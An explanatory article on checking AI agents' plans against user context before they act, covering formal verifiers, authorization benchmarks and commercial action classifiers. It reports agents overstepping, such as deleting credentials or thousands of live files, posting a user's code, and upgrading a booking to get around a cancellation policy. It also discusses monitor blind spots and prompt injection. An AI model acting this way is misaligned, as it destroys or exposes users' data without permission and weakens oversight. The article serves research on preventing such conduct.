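# Training AI agents to check a plan against the user's context before acting

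## What it means to judge a plan before carrying it out

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages and change files. In plan evaluation, a trained model judges the agent's plan before the agent carries out any of it. The model judges the plan against the particular user's request, permissions and circumstances.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds that old files fill most of the drive and plans to delete every file older than two years. The plan would work, since the agent has the access rights and commands it needs, and deleting the files would free plenty of space. But some weeks earlier the user wrote, in a message the agent can read, that an audit of old records was under way, so deleting those records now could do serious damage. A second user with the same drive and the same request, but no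 audit, would be happy with the same plan. Because the plan is identical in both cases, the agent can't tell them apart by studying the plan more closely.

### The parts of the check

A plan is a sequence of intended steps, written down before the agent carries out any of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, represents a plan as π = (a1, a2, ..., an), where each a is something the agent can do with its tools. An action is a single step that the agent is about to take. A trajectory is the record of a run's messages, actions and results. The distinction matters because most experiments concern single actions or finished trajectories, and a model that judges one command well may do badly on a plan of forty steps.

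The planner proposes a plan, and the plan evaluator judges it. They can be one model under two prompts or two separate models. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a guide for engineers, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe a system in which an executor starts on the first step only after a verifier has inspected the planner's plan. They recommend that an automated verifier differ from the planner in prompt, persona or model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

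User context is whatever the evaluator can know about this user that bears on the plan: the request, earlier messages, preferences, permissions, circumstances. With c for the context and p for the plan, the evaluator is a function:

E(c, p) = the probability, given c, that this user would accept the results of p if fully informed.

Under this definition, judging a plan means considering "this user" rather than the average user, and the plan's "results" rather than how well it reads. The user must also be "fully informed", so approval doesn't count if they click yes without knowing that the audit records are among the old files.

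Some invented numbers show how much E depends on c. Suppose the user would accept the deletion with probability 0.02 if someone still needs the old files, and with probability 0.95 if nobody does. Given the audit message, the evaluator assigns a 90% chance that someone needs them, so E = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.11. For the second user it assigns a 2% chance, and E is about 0.93. The plan is the same in both cases, and so is the user's attitude to losing files that matter. An evaluator that never received the message would give 0.93 for both users, which is far too high for the first.

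### Five targets that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a plan good may mean any of five things.

| Target | Question | How a shared-drive plan can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Can every step run, in this order, with the tools and rights the agent has? | It moves files to a server the agent cannot reach |
| Safe | Does it avoid serious harm to the user and to others? | The user wants the records gone before the auditors read them, and the plan would achieve that |
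| Authorized | Has the user permitted this? | The user asked only for a list of what takes up room |
| Preferred | Is this how the user would want it done? | The user allows deletion but likes old files compressed first |
| Useful | Does it reach the goal? | The old files are small text documents, and the drive stays full |

Validity is the most mechanical of these, and a program can check much of it with exact rules. Authorization causes the most trouble in practice, because an action that exceeds the user's permission often looks like good work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a directory of five files, two of them trash. Another file was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of some production credentials, and three of the four agents deleted it. A test of task completion would pass those runs, since the trash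 was gone.

Qu and colleagues call such an action overeager. They formally define an overeager operation as one that lies outside the set A of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, and that also changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what a prompt authorizes implicitly. The harm need not be dramatic. In a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts it as overreach when an agent reads the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. That action may well be useful, but the task did not authorize it.

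A test for harm can miss actions that the user did not authorize. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) analyses finished runs and finds that agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not direct harm followed. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) illustrates the difference with single actions. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. That request reasonably covers moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, but not deleting it permanently, even though the agent can do either.

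People do not agree on where permission ends. In twelve of Pochampally's matched pairs, the proposed action stays the same while the instruction changes, for example from "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" to a request only to review the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, ten models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The share of votes for going ahead among three human annotators fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. Three computer-science students and twelve pairs are a weak basis for any general figure, but the result is evidence against treating authorization as a fact that an evaluator can look up.

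Some definitions combine several targets. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, and defines a single action as aligned when it meets three conditions. The action must serve the user's instruction and nobody else's, which rules out prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). It must have no unauthorized or undesired consequences. It must also be reasonable to see the action as contributing to the task. An inefficient or failed attempt can still be aligned, so a detector built to this definition could pass every step of a plan that the user would find exasperating.

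E(c, p) is closest to "preferred". It also covers usefulness and much of safety, since an informed user will reject a plan that loses needed records or leaves the drive full. But E can be high for a harmful plan, because the user who wants to hide records from the auditors would accept the deletion. It can also be high for an unauthorized plan, because a user may be content afterwards with something they never permitted, or could not have permitted because some files on a shared drive belong to colleagues. A system that uses E therefore also needs separate tests of safety and authorization.

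### Before, during or after

A check can run before execution begins, before each action, or after the run ends. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 use checks before execution, 8 before each action, and 6 after the run. The other 9 have no defined time for the check.

Before execution, the evaluator has the entire plan and no step has been taken, so a rejected plan only has to be rewritten. This is also the only point at which the evaluator can assess all the steps together while every one is still avoidable. For example, it can flag a plan to delete every folder from 2022 during an audit, even though deleting one would be unremarkable. This requires a complete plan, but many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, and most of the pre-execution methods in the survey need a fixed, finite workflow. The evaluator also lacks any information that only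 execution will reveal, such as which files match "every file older than two years".

An evaluator that checks each action before it runs has that list, because it receives the history so far and the exact command. It may detect that one of the matching folders bears the auditor's name. But it cannot assess a step that the agent has not yet generated. If the auditor's folder is fourth in line, three folders are already gone by the time the evaluator checks the command that affects it.

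An evaluator that judges a run after it ends also knows the results, so judging is easier, but it is too late to prevent harm. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent followed links that pointed back to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. A check of the plan might well have missed this, because the developer had asked for the copying, repairing and testing. The error was in one delete command, and an evaluator checking that command could have caught it only if it knew about the links.

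In *StepGuard* (2026), the same guard model can judge either a finished trajectory or a candidate action, given the history so far. When it judges a candidate action, the input doesn't include the action's outcome, so accuracy on finished trajectories is weak evidence of accuracy on candidate actions.

Human reviewers also reject plans more often than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many users approve single requests by reflex, which is probably part of the explanation. But most single commands are routine, and users who reject a plan may only want the task done another way, so the gap does not measure how many bad actions users approve. It does suggest that users have more feedback on plans, which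 is a reason to want an evaluator that can anticipate that feedback.

### Scores, verdicts and two kinds of error

Most plan evaluators are adapted from the reward model, a model trained to give a higher score to the output that people, or some other source of labels, judged better. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a pretrained language model reads the request and response together and a linear map converts its final internal representation into a single number. A plan evaluator reads the context and plan instead. For agents more generally, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines a reward model as one that scores actions or trajectories.

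A generative verifier writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The name comes from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which treats reward modelling as next-token prediction, the task language models already perform. For the shared drive, such a verifier could write that the deletion conflicts with the audit message, and the user could read and correct that reasoning. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) points out that the verdicts of existing generative verifiers are still a coarse yes or no.

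Neither a score nor a yes-or-no verdict is automatically E(c, p). A plan that scores 3.1 ranks above one that scores 2.4, but the scores don't give the probability that the user will accept either plan. A "no" could mean a 5% chance of acceptance or a 45% chance. Converting these outputs into reliable probabilities is a separate task.

Whatever form its output takes, an evaluator can make two kinds of error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines a rate for each on single actions, and the definitions also apply to plans. The false-negative rate is the share of bad plans that the evaluator lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable plans that it blocks. An evaluator that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless. With E as the score, the balance between the two rates depends on the threshold. The second user's plan was right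 and scored 0.93, so it goes ahead at a threshold of 0.90 but is blocked at 0.95.

The two rates are easy to misread because the false-positive rate is a share of acceptable plans, while the false-negative rate is a share of bad ones. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 acceptable plans and 10 bad ones, and the evaluator has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It stops 50 of the acceptable plans and 9 of the bad ones. More than four in five of its objections are then mistaken, so users will learn to ignore them.

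### Where the idea comes from

The trained judge comes from work on reward modelling for agents. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve from a user's feedback, and that an agent then learn how to achieve it through reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). They assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A plan evaluator cannot rely on that assumption directly, because it must first predict the outcome.

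The other source is Paul Christiano's earlier proposal of approval-directed agents, which choose each action by predicting how highly a human overseer would rate it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the rule as picking the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would think *a* good "upon reflection". The words "fully informed" in the definition of E serve the same purpose as "upon reflection". Christiano's agent uses predicted approval to select its actions, whereas a plan evaluator in its simplest role passes or blocks what a planner has proposed on other grounds.

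Defining E(c, p) is much easier than estimating it. The open questions are how well a trained model can estimate it from the context available before the agent acts, and when its estimates are likely to be wrong.

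## Checks that exact rules can make, and what they leave to judgement

If someone has written down what each step of a plan requires and what it changes, a program can check the steps in order and determine for certain whether the plan is valid. This method comes from classical planning, a branch of AI that treats plans as mathematical objects.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task by a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state s0, a set of goal states G and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can run, and its effects are the facts it changes. γ(s, a) has no value if a precondition of a fails in s. To check a plan (a1, ..., an), the program computes s1 = γ(s0, a1), then s2 =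 γ(s1, a2), and so on. The plan is executable if all these values exist, and valid if the last state is also in G.

Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description consists of a domain file with the possible facts and actions, and a task file with the objects, the initial state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

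Suppose the shared drive has 50 of its 1,000 GB free, the old files take up 600 GB, and the goal is to have 300 GB free.

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all files older than two years | The agent can read the drive | Yes, from the start | The agent has the list |
| Delete every file on the list | The list exists, and the agent has write access | Yes: step 1 made the list, and the access was there from the start | The files are gone, and free space rises to 650 GB |
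| Report the free space | The agent can read the drive | Yes | The user has the figure |

The final state has 650 GB free, so the plan passes the goal test. It also passes for the user whose records are under audit, because the state doesn't include the audit and deletion has no precondition about audits.

A check like this still catches many failures. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had four older models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, write complete plans for 40 solvable tasks under six prompting strategies. Depending on the strategy, between 46% and 64% of the plans contained a step that could not run, and those plans made up 89% of all failures. VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL plans, reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, which gives the planner something specific to repair.

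### Whether a language model can run the check itself

Tracking preconditions through a plan is tedious but not obviously difficult, so researchers hoped that language models could check their own plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, using 100 problems from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a hand stacks blocks into towers. One GPT-4 prompt wrote a plan and a second verified it. If the second rejected the plan, the first tried again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems without verification, 55% when it verified its own plans, and 88% when VAL verified them.

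The GPT-4 verifier had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid, a false-negative rate of 84% (the paper calls these errors false positives). This rate probably overstates how often GPT-4 approves invalid plans, because the loop stopped at the first approval, so the final plans were disproportionately ones it had wrongly approved. When GPT-4 checked 500 Blocksworld plans in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), it approved only 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones.

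Their more damaging result came from an obfuscated version of the same domain, which replaced the names of actions with unrelated words such as "succumb". The logic of the problems was unchanged, but GPT-4 now rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, so it had evidently been relying on the familiar names.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. They proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics each test it for a different kind of fault. If the critics object, the model receives their objections and tries again. A plan that passes all the critics is correct insofar as their rules are correct, but the system finds such a plan only if the model suggests one.

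Later evidence contradicts the claim that models cannot do this. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through its own plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions and writing out the resulting state, in effect filling in the table above. This raised its Blocksworld accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% with no external verifier. On a harder set of delivery problems, accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

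Newer models are much better at planning. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks modelled on those of an international planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best classical planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. These tasks tested writing plans rather than checking them. On checking, Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.3% when classifying whether plans conformed to a specification.

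Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, however, found no benefit from a critic that reviewed each action before it ran. Actions with unmet preconditions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic was the same model as the planner, and all four models tested were older ones not trained for long reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to current models. But the critic also had only the planner's information and could not look up the state, and a stronger model under the same restrictions would have the same limitation.

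The argument for external checkers is therefore narrower than it was in 2024. It still holds where the rules are written so that a program can run them, because the program takes little compute and does not miss a violated precondition. Even Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to determine which of Gemini's plans were valid.

### Proving that a plan follows written policies

Classical verification checks one fixed sequence of steps. An agent that handles airline bookings needs a plan with branches, because the right action depends on what it finds in the reservation. It must also follow the airline's policies, which limit how it may reach its goal.

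*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. The planner writes its plan as a small program made up of stages. The agent may move from one stage to the next only when a condition called a guard is met, and each move makes at most one tool call. For every stage s, the verifier derives a formula Σ(s) describing everything that could be true when the agent arrives there. It then checks three properties.

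Every tool has a contract, made up of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. If the plan calls tool a at stage s under guard g, the verifier must prove that Σ(s) and g together imply the precondition of a.

The *progress* check requires that the agent can reach every stage and that at least one guard is true at every stage before the end. A plan with one branch for bookings under 24 hours old and another for bookings over 24 hours old would fail, because a booking exactly 24 hours old fits neither.

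Policy compliance can be checked by writing each policy as a logical formula about the tool calls in a run. The formula must hold at the end of every path through the plan. For example, one airline policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. Its formula requires every cancellation to follow a call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that no flight had been flown.

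Soteria translates all this into Dafny, a language with an automatic program verifier. For the proof, it adds a log that records each relevant tool call's step number, inputs and result. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if it was booked no more than 24 hours ago. On the path that ends in cancellation, the log has no check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects the plan. The planner receives the reason and can retry up to eight times.

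Checking every path also lets Soteria enforce rules about what must happen after an action. One of its rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back later. A monitor that checks one proposed action at a time can block a write, but it cannot ensure that the agent reads the file afterward.

A second component checks each action during the run against the same formulas and blocks violations. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to proceed. Blocking alone can leave an agent unable to continue or lead it to try to get around the block. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which blocking stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly.

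He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and scored the finished runs. No run broke a formalized rule. The table gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which did best of the four. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and the command line.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed with no rule broken, no guardrail | Completed with no rule broken, Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
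|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

The perfect compliance is less impressive than it sounds because the runtime component enforces the same rules that define a violation. When He and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Checking single actions brought both counts to zero.

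The verified plan probably helps more with finishing the task, though this depends on how many attempts the planner gets. With eight retries, GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 50% for the best rival, a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec. Over five runs with three retries, the averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without any guardrail.

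### Simple rules first, then a model's judgement

Most agents write their plans in ordinary language, which Dafny cannot read, but rules can still check the form of such a plan. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) does this with eleven "gates", which are short pieces of ordinary code. Nine look for structural faults such as duplicate steps, steps that refer to later or missing steps, and tools that don't exist. The other two apply only to arithmetic questions. If a plan passes the gates, a language model judges whether its steps would answer the question, assuming that each step succeeds.

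The pilot covered only 47 runs on five questions, each of which required combining facts from several paragraphs, and used a model with only 8 billion parameters. The model judge rejected all five plans it reviewed. A recurring reason was that the plan did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another, which no plan can do before the search results arrive. After repeated rejections, the system answered without a plan, which happened to help. Runs without a plan were right 12 times out of 15, while runs that carried one out were right once in 12. Someone who looked only at the final answers might have concluded that the judge was good at spotting bad plans.

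Rules, which run without a model, accounted for eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. But Afoud and Wu count a correction whenever a retry gives a different answer that the system accepts, even if that answer is wrong. The agents with gates also had other controls, such as a block on repeating the same action, so the pilot cannot isolate what the gates contributed.

Each step of one plan was well formed, so the plan passed the gates, but its second step asked for a person and its third asked who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the second. Afoud and Wu propose a rule that would have caught this fault by comparing the type of each result with the type the next step needs. They also recommend running a model judge during development and writing rules for the faults it repeatedly finds. This works for faults of form, but it can't produce a rule for deciding whether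 a particular user still needs particular files.

### Turning what a user wants into a specification

Soteria's guarantees cover only the rules that the researchers wrote down. They formalized 98 rules for the three benchmarks, which took a few hours per benchmark. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers checked them by hand against the policies. They still found missing and wrongly encoded rules while auditing the results.

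A formula can also match a policy's wording but miss its purpose. In one unguarded run that He and colleagues describe, a user wanted to cancel two reservations. The airline allows cancellation of business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their published eligibility formula is satisfied if an earlier lookup showed a business-class cabin, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that no flight had been flown would apparently pass.

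Fixed rules are also the same for everyone. One of the Toolathlon rules forbids deleting data files. Applied to the shared drive, it would stop the plan both for the user with the audit and for the second user, who wants those files gone. Relaxing the rule would let the plan through for both. The specification has to include the audit to treat the two users differently.

That is easy in principle. Someone adds a fact, needed(f), meaning that a person still needs file f, and makes its absence a precondition of deleting f. The first user's plan then fails at step 2 and the second user's plan passes. But needed(f) has to come from a message written weeks earlier in ordinary language. An airline can spend a few hours formalizing a policy that applies to every customer, but nobody will do that for each message a user sends. A language model would have to translate the messages instead.

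Earlier models were bad at translating plain language into formal specifications. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o turned descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Current models very likely do better. But those descriptions were written to specify a problem, unlike a remark about an audit, which may be harder to translate.

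Errors in translation are hard to notice because the later stages still work correctly. Suppose the audit covers records from 2021 to 2023, but the model marks only the 2022 folder as needed. The planner then proposes to keep that folder and delete the other two. The verifier proves that the plan deletes no file marked as needed. The user therefore sees a verified plan, even though it would delete two years of records that the audit needs.

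A rough calculation shows how much the accuracy of translation can matter. Assume that 10% of an agent's plans would violate one of the user's wishes, that a correct translation of the wish catches all of them, and that a wrong translation catches none. If 34.2% of translations are correct, 6.8% of the plans that pass still violate the wish, which is not much better than the 10% with no check. If 90% are correct, 1.1% do. Dantas and colleagues found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% of translations were wrong.

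Asking the user can reduce the errors. Some of the translation systems in their survey ask the user when a requirement is ambiguous, although they still make mistakes on novel requirements. Kambhampati and colleagues propose having a language model draft a description of the user's preferences and a person correct it before any solver uses it. Both methods work best for wishes that the user knows are relevant. The user with the audit may not think of the audit when asking for more space, and would then have no reason to correct a draft that omits it.

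Another option is to keep the rule exact and let a model supply the fact it checks. Soteria's plans can already ask a language model to choose suitable flights. A rule then confirms that the flights have enough seats, but it cannot confirm that the passenger would like them. On the shared drive, a model could read the messages and decide whether needed(f) is true. But the rule accepts only true or false, so the model would have to report a 90% chance that someone needs the old files as true.

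## What the evaluator is shown about the user

An evaluator can put the chance that someone needs the old files at 90% only if it has read the message about the audit. Whether it has read the message depends partly on where the user wrote it. A message to the agent is part of their conversation, but the agent has to use a tool to fetch a message the user sent to colleagues, and some deployed evaluators never see tool results.

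The table sorts user context into six kinds, with the usual route to the evaluator and the usual way each goes out of date.

| Kind of context | On the shared drive | How it reaches the evaluator | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "Free up some space" | As a user message | A colleague clears the drive first |
| Earlier messages | An audit is under way | In the conversation history or a summary of it | The audit ends, or the summary omits it |
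| Standing preferences | Compress old files before deleting any | From stored memory or a file of instructions | The user's habits change and the file doesn't |
| Permissions | The agent may delete files in this folder | From settings and access rights | The project ends but the permission remains |
| Personal circumstances | The user answers to the auditors | From a profile, often inferred from past chats | The user changes jobs |
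| State of files and accounts | Which files match, and who opened them last | From a tool result or a direct query | Someone edits a file after the query |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically compacts long conversations, even with models that can take in a million tokens. An evaluator that receives only the compacted version may not see that the user mentioned an audit weeks before.

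Permissions have the opposite problem, because they persist. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote copies configured for the current repository. Users can add their company's other repositories and storage in a settings file, according to Anthropic's documentation, and each entry stays there until someone removes it. By contrast, if the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, denies an action and the user overrides the denial, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. That approval has little time to go stale, but the user has to give it again every time.

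A written permission can also be broader than the user intended. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice allows any command. Claude Code disables such broad rules while its classifier is running.

### Serving the goal and being authorized

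An evaluator that is shown the user's request can check whether an action is relevant, meaning that it helps towards the user's goal, or whether it is authorized, meaning that the user has permitted it. If the user asks the agent to free up space, deleting old files is clearly relevant, but it is much less clear whether the request authorizes it.

In Google's Chrome browser, a model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action that the browsing agent proposes. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), it mainly checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. This test is suited to catching prompt injection, the threat that most concerns Parker. If the user is shopping for a T-shirt, an injected instruction to send away their data does not serve that goal. But paying for the T-shirt does, even if the user wanted to see it first.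 Chrome therefore has a separate layer that tries to get the user's confirmation before purchases, payments and messages.

Anthropic gave Claude Code's classifier the stricter test, with a prompt that treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to act. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", which authorized a deletion, but the agent guessed which job to delete. It tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

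Even with this prompt, the classifier has trouble judging whether the user authorized an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Codex's reviewer also has to judge consent from the conversation, since it approves some nominally risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and discerning what the user intended.

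*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) measures how far agents exceed a request when the extra steps look relevant. For example, a banking agent needs one tool call to report a balance, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight domains, with six tools in each. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that the literal wording of each request requires, and a program, rather than a model judge, compares it with the set the agent calls.

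All seven models exceeded the minimum on average, ranging from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Each request had precise, moderate and vague versions with the same minimal set. Agents called almost nothing beyond the minimum for precise requests, but 2.7 times the minimum for vague ones.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this with a standard result about decisions with unequal costs. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of omitting a needed tool, and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺ and omitting it has an expected cost of θc⁻, so calling it is better whenever

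θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻).

If omitting a needed tool call is nine times as bad as making an unneeded one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 0.1 probability of being needed. With a vague request, more tools exceed that threshold. This threshold model describes the agents' behaviour, not what they compute internally. If it is roughly right, an evaluator that weighs the two errors as the planner does will approve most of the unneeded calls, so its instructions or training need to penalise unneeded access more heavily.

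The literal standard is stricter than many people's own. Human annotators judged 340 of the excess calls and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was precise, 93.3% were unwanted and none were wanted. When it was vague, 63.9% were unwanted and 15.6% were wanted. If an evaluator enforced the literal wording of vague requests, more than a third of the calls it blocked would be neutral or wanted by these annotators' standards.

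When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a list of exactly the tools they needed, the agents stopped making extra calls and still called 95% of the required tools. But when the list included surplus tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion to the number added. A nearly correct list therefore gives limited protection, and in practice nobody has the exact list in advance.

AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tests finished trajectories. Each task has a contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and specific actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the agent is allowed to consult a forum about a programming error but not to post there, yet it publishes the user's code in a reply. Of the 286 tasks, 44 come directly from documented incidents and the rest are variations on them. Four models attempted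 every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, producing 6,864 trajectories.

Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the trajectories. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task (19.1%), and more reasoning hardly changed the overall rate. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a check designed only for injection would miss much of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because some tasks may prompt both more questions and more restraint.

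Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each trajectory contained an unauthorized action. A human annotator independently labelled 100 of the trajectories and agreed with it on 97. The contract already specified which actions were unauthorized, so the judges only had to determine whether the agent took one. Pochampally found that people disagree about where permission ends, but those annotators had to locate the boundary themselves. A plan evaluator also has to locate the boundary, and the 97% agreement doesn't show that it can.

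### Deriving a permitted scope from the request

A system can try to write the contract itself. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a structured scope from the user's request and uses it to trace prompt injections after an incident. Its experiments concern finished trajectories, but an evaluator could apply the same kind of scope to planned steps.

In the main example, the user asks the agent to summarize a payroll spreadsheet if the total exceeds $1 million and to send only the summary to an external auditor. The system splits the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending a resource. It then looks up each class in a knowledge base that describes what the operation covers, what it usually requires first, what may happen if it fails, which targets are in scope and what to check.

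The resulting scope allows the agent to locate and read the spreadsheet. The user mentioned neither step, but summarizing the file requires both. The scope also allows the agent to send the summary, but only to the auditor and only if the total exceeds $1 million.

The system checks each tool call against the action, target and any constraints in each step of this scope. A call matches a step if it violates none of the three, and counts as authorized if it matches at least one step. Emailing the auditor the spreadsheet itself would fail because the scope restricts the content to the summary, even though the action and recipient are right.

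Sometimes a request gives a file limited authority. If the user says "Pay the bill in bill.txt", the agent may take the payee and the amount from the file, but nothing else. If the user tells the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the agent may follow the manual's steps. If the manual then refers to a spreadsheet, the agent may use the spreadsheet as data but may not follow steps in it.

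For the shared drive, this method would still need a model to decide whether "free up some space" permits deletion. It would also miss the audit, because it builds the scope only from the request and general knowledge of operations.

### What different evaluators read

The evaluators in Chrome, Claude Code and Codex all judge single actions, but their designers chose different inputs.

| Evaluator | From the user | From the agent | From tools and the environment |
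|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | The stated goal | Metadata about the proposed action | No unfiltered web content |
| Claude Code's classifier | Messages | Tool calls, without the agent's prose | No tool results, but some facts about the repository |
| Codex's reviewer | Messages | Visible updates and tool calls, without hidden reasoning | Relevant tool results, and occasional read-only checks of its own |

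Anthropic compared several inputs for the classifier that decides whether to block Claude Code's actions, and chose user messages plus tool calls. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it let the fewest bad actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its action favourably. The test set has only 52 actions and Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, so this is modest evidence for leaving out the agent's messages and tool results.

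Zhang and colleagues give some separate evidence for distrusting the agent's explanations. In their SelfAudit method, the agent lists its planned tool calls, justifies each from the user's words, and removes those it can't justify before running any. On moderate and vague requests, adding only the justifications increased the number of calls from 2.28 to 2.42 times the minimum. Writing a reason for a call seems to have made agents more willing to keep it. Adding only the removal step reduced calls to 1.74 times the minimum, and adding both steps reduced them to 1.68 times. With both, however, agents called 89% of the required tools, down from 94%.

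Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of leaving out tool results. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that more context did help an automated reviewer of code changes. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. The reviewer was judging existing code, which is easier to inspect than the results of a plan. But the finding plausibly applies to a planned deletion too, since the harm depends on who else uses the files and the plan may not include that information.

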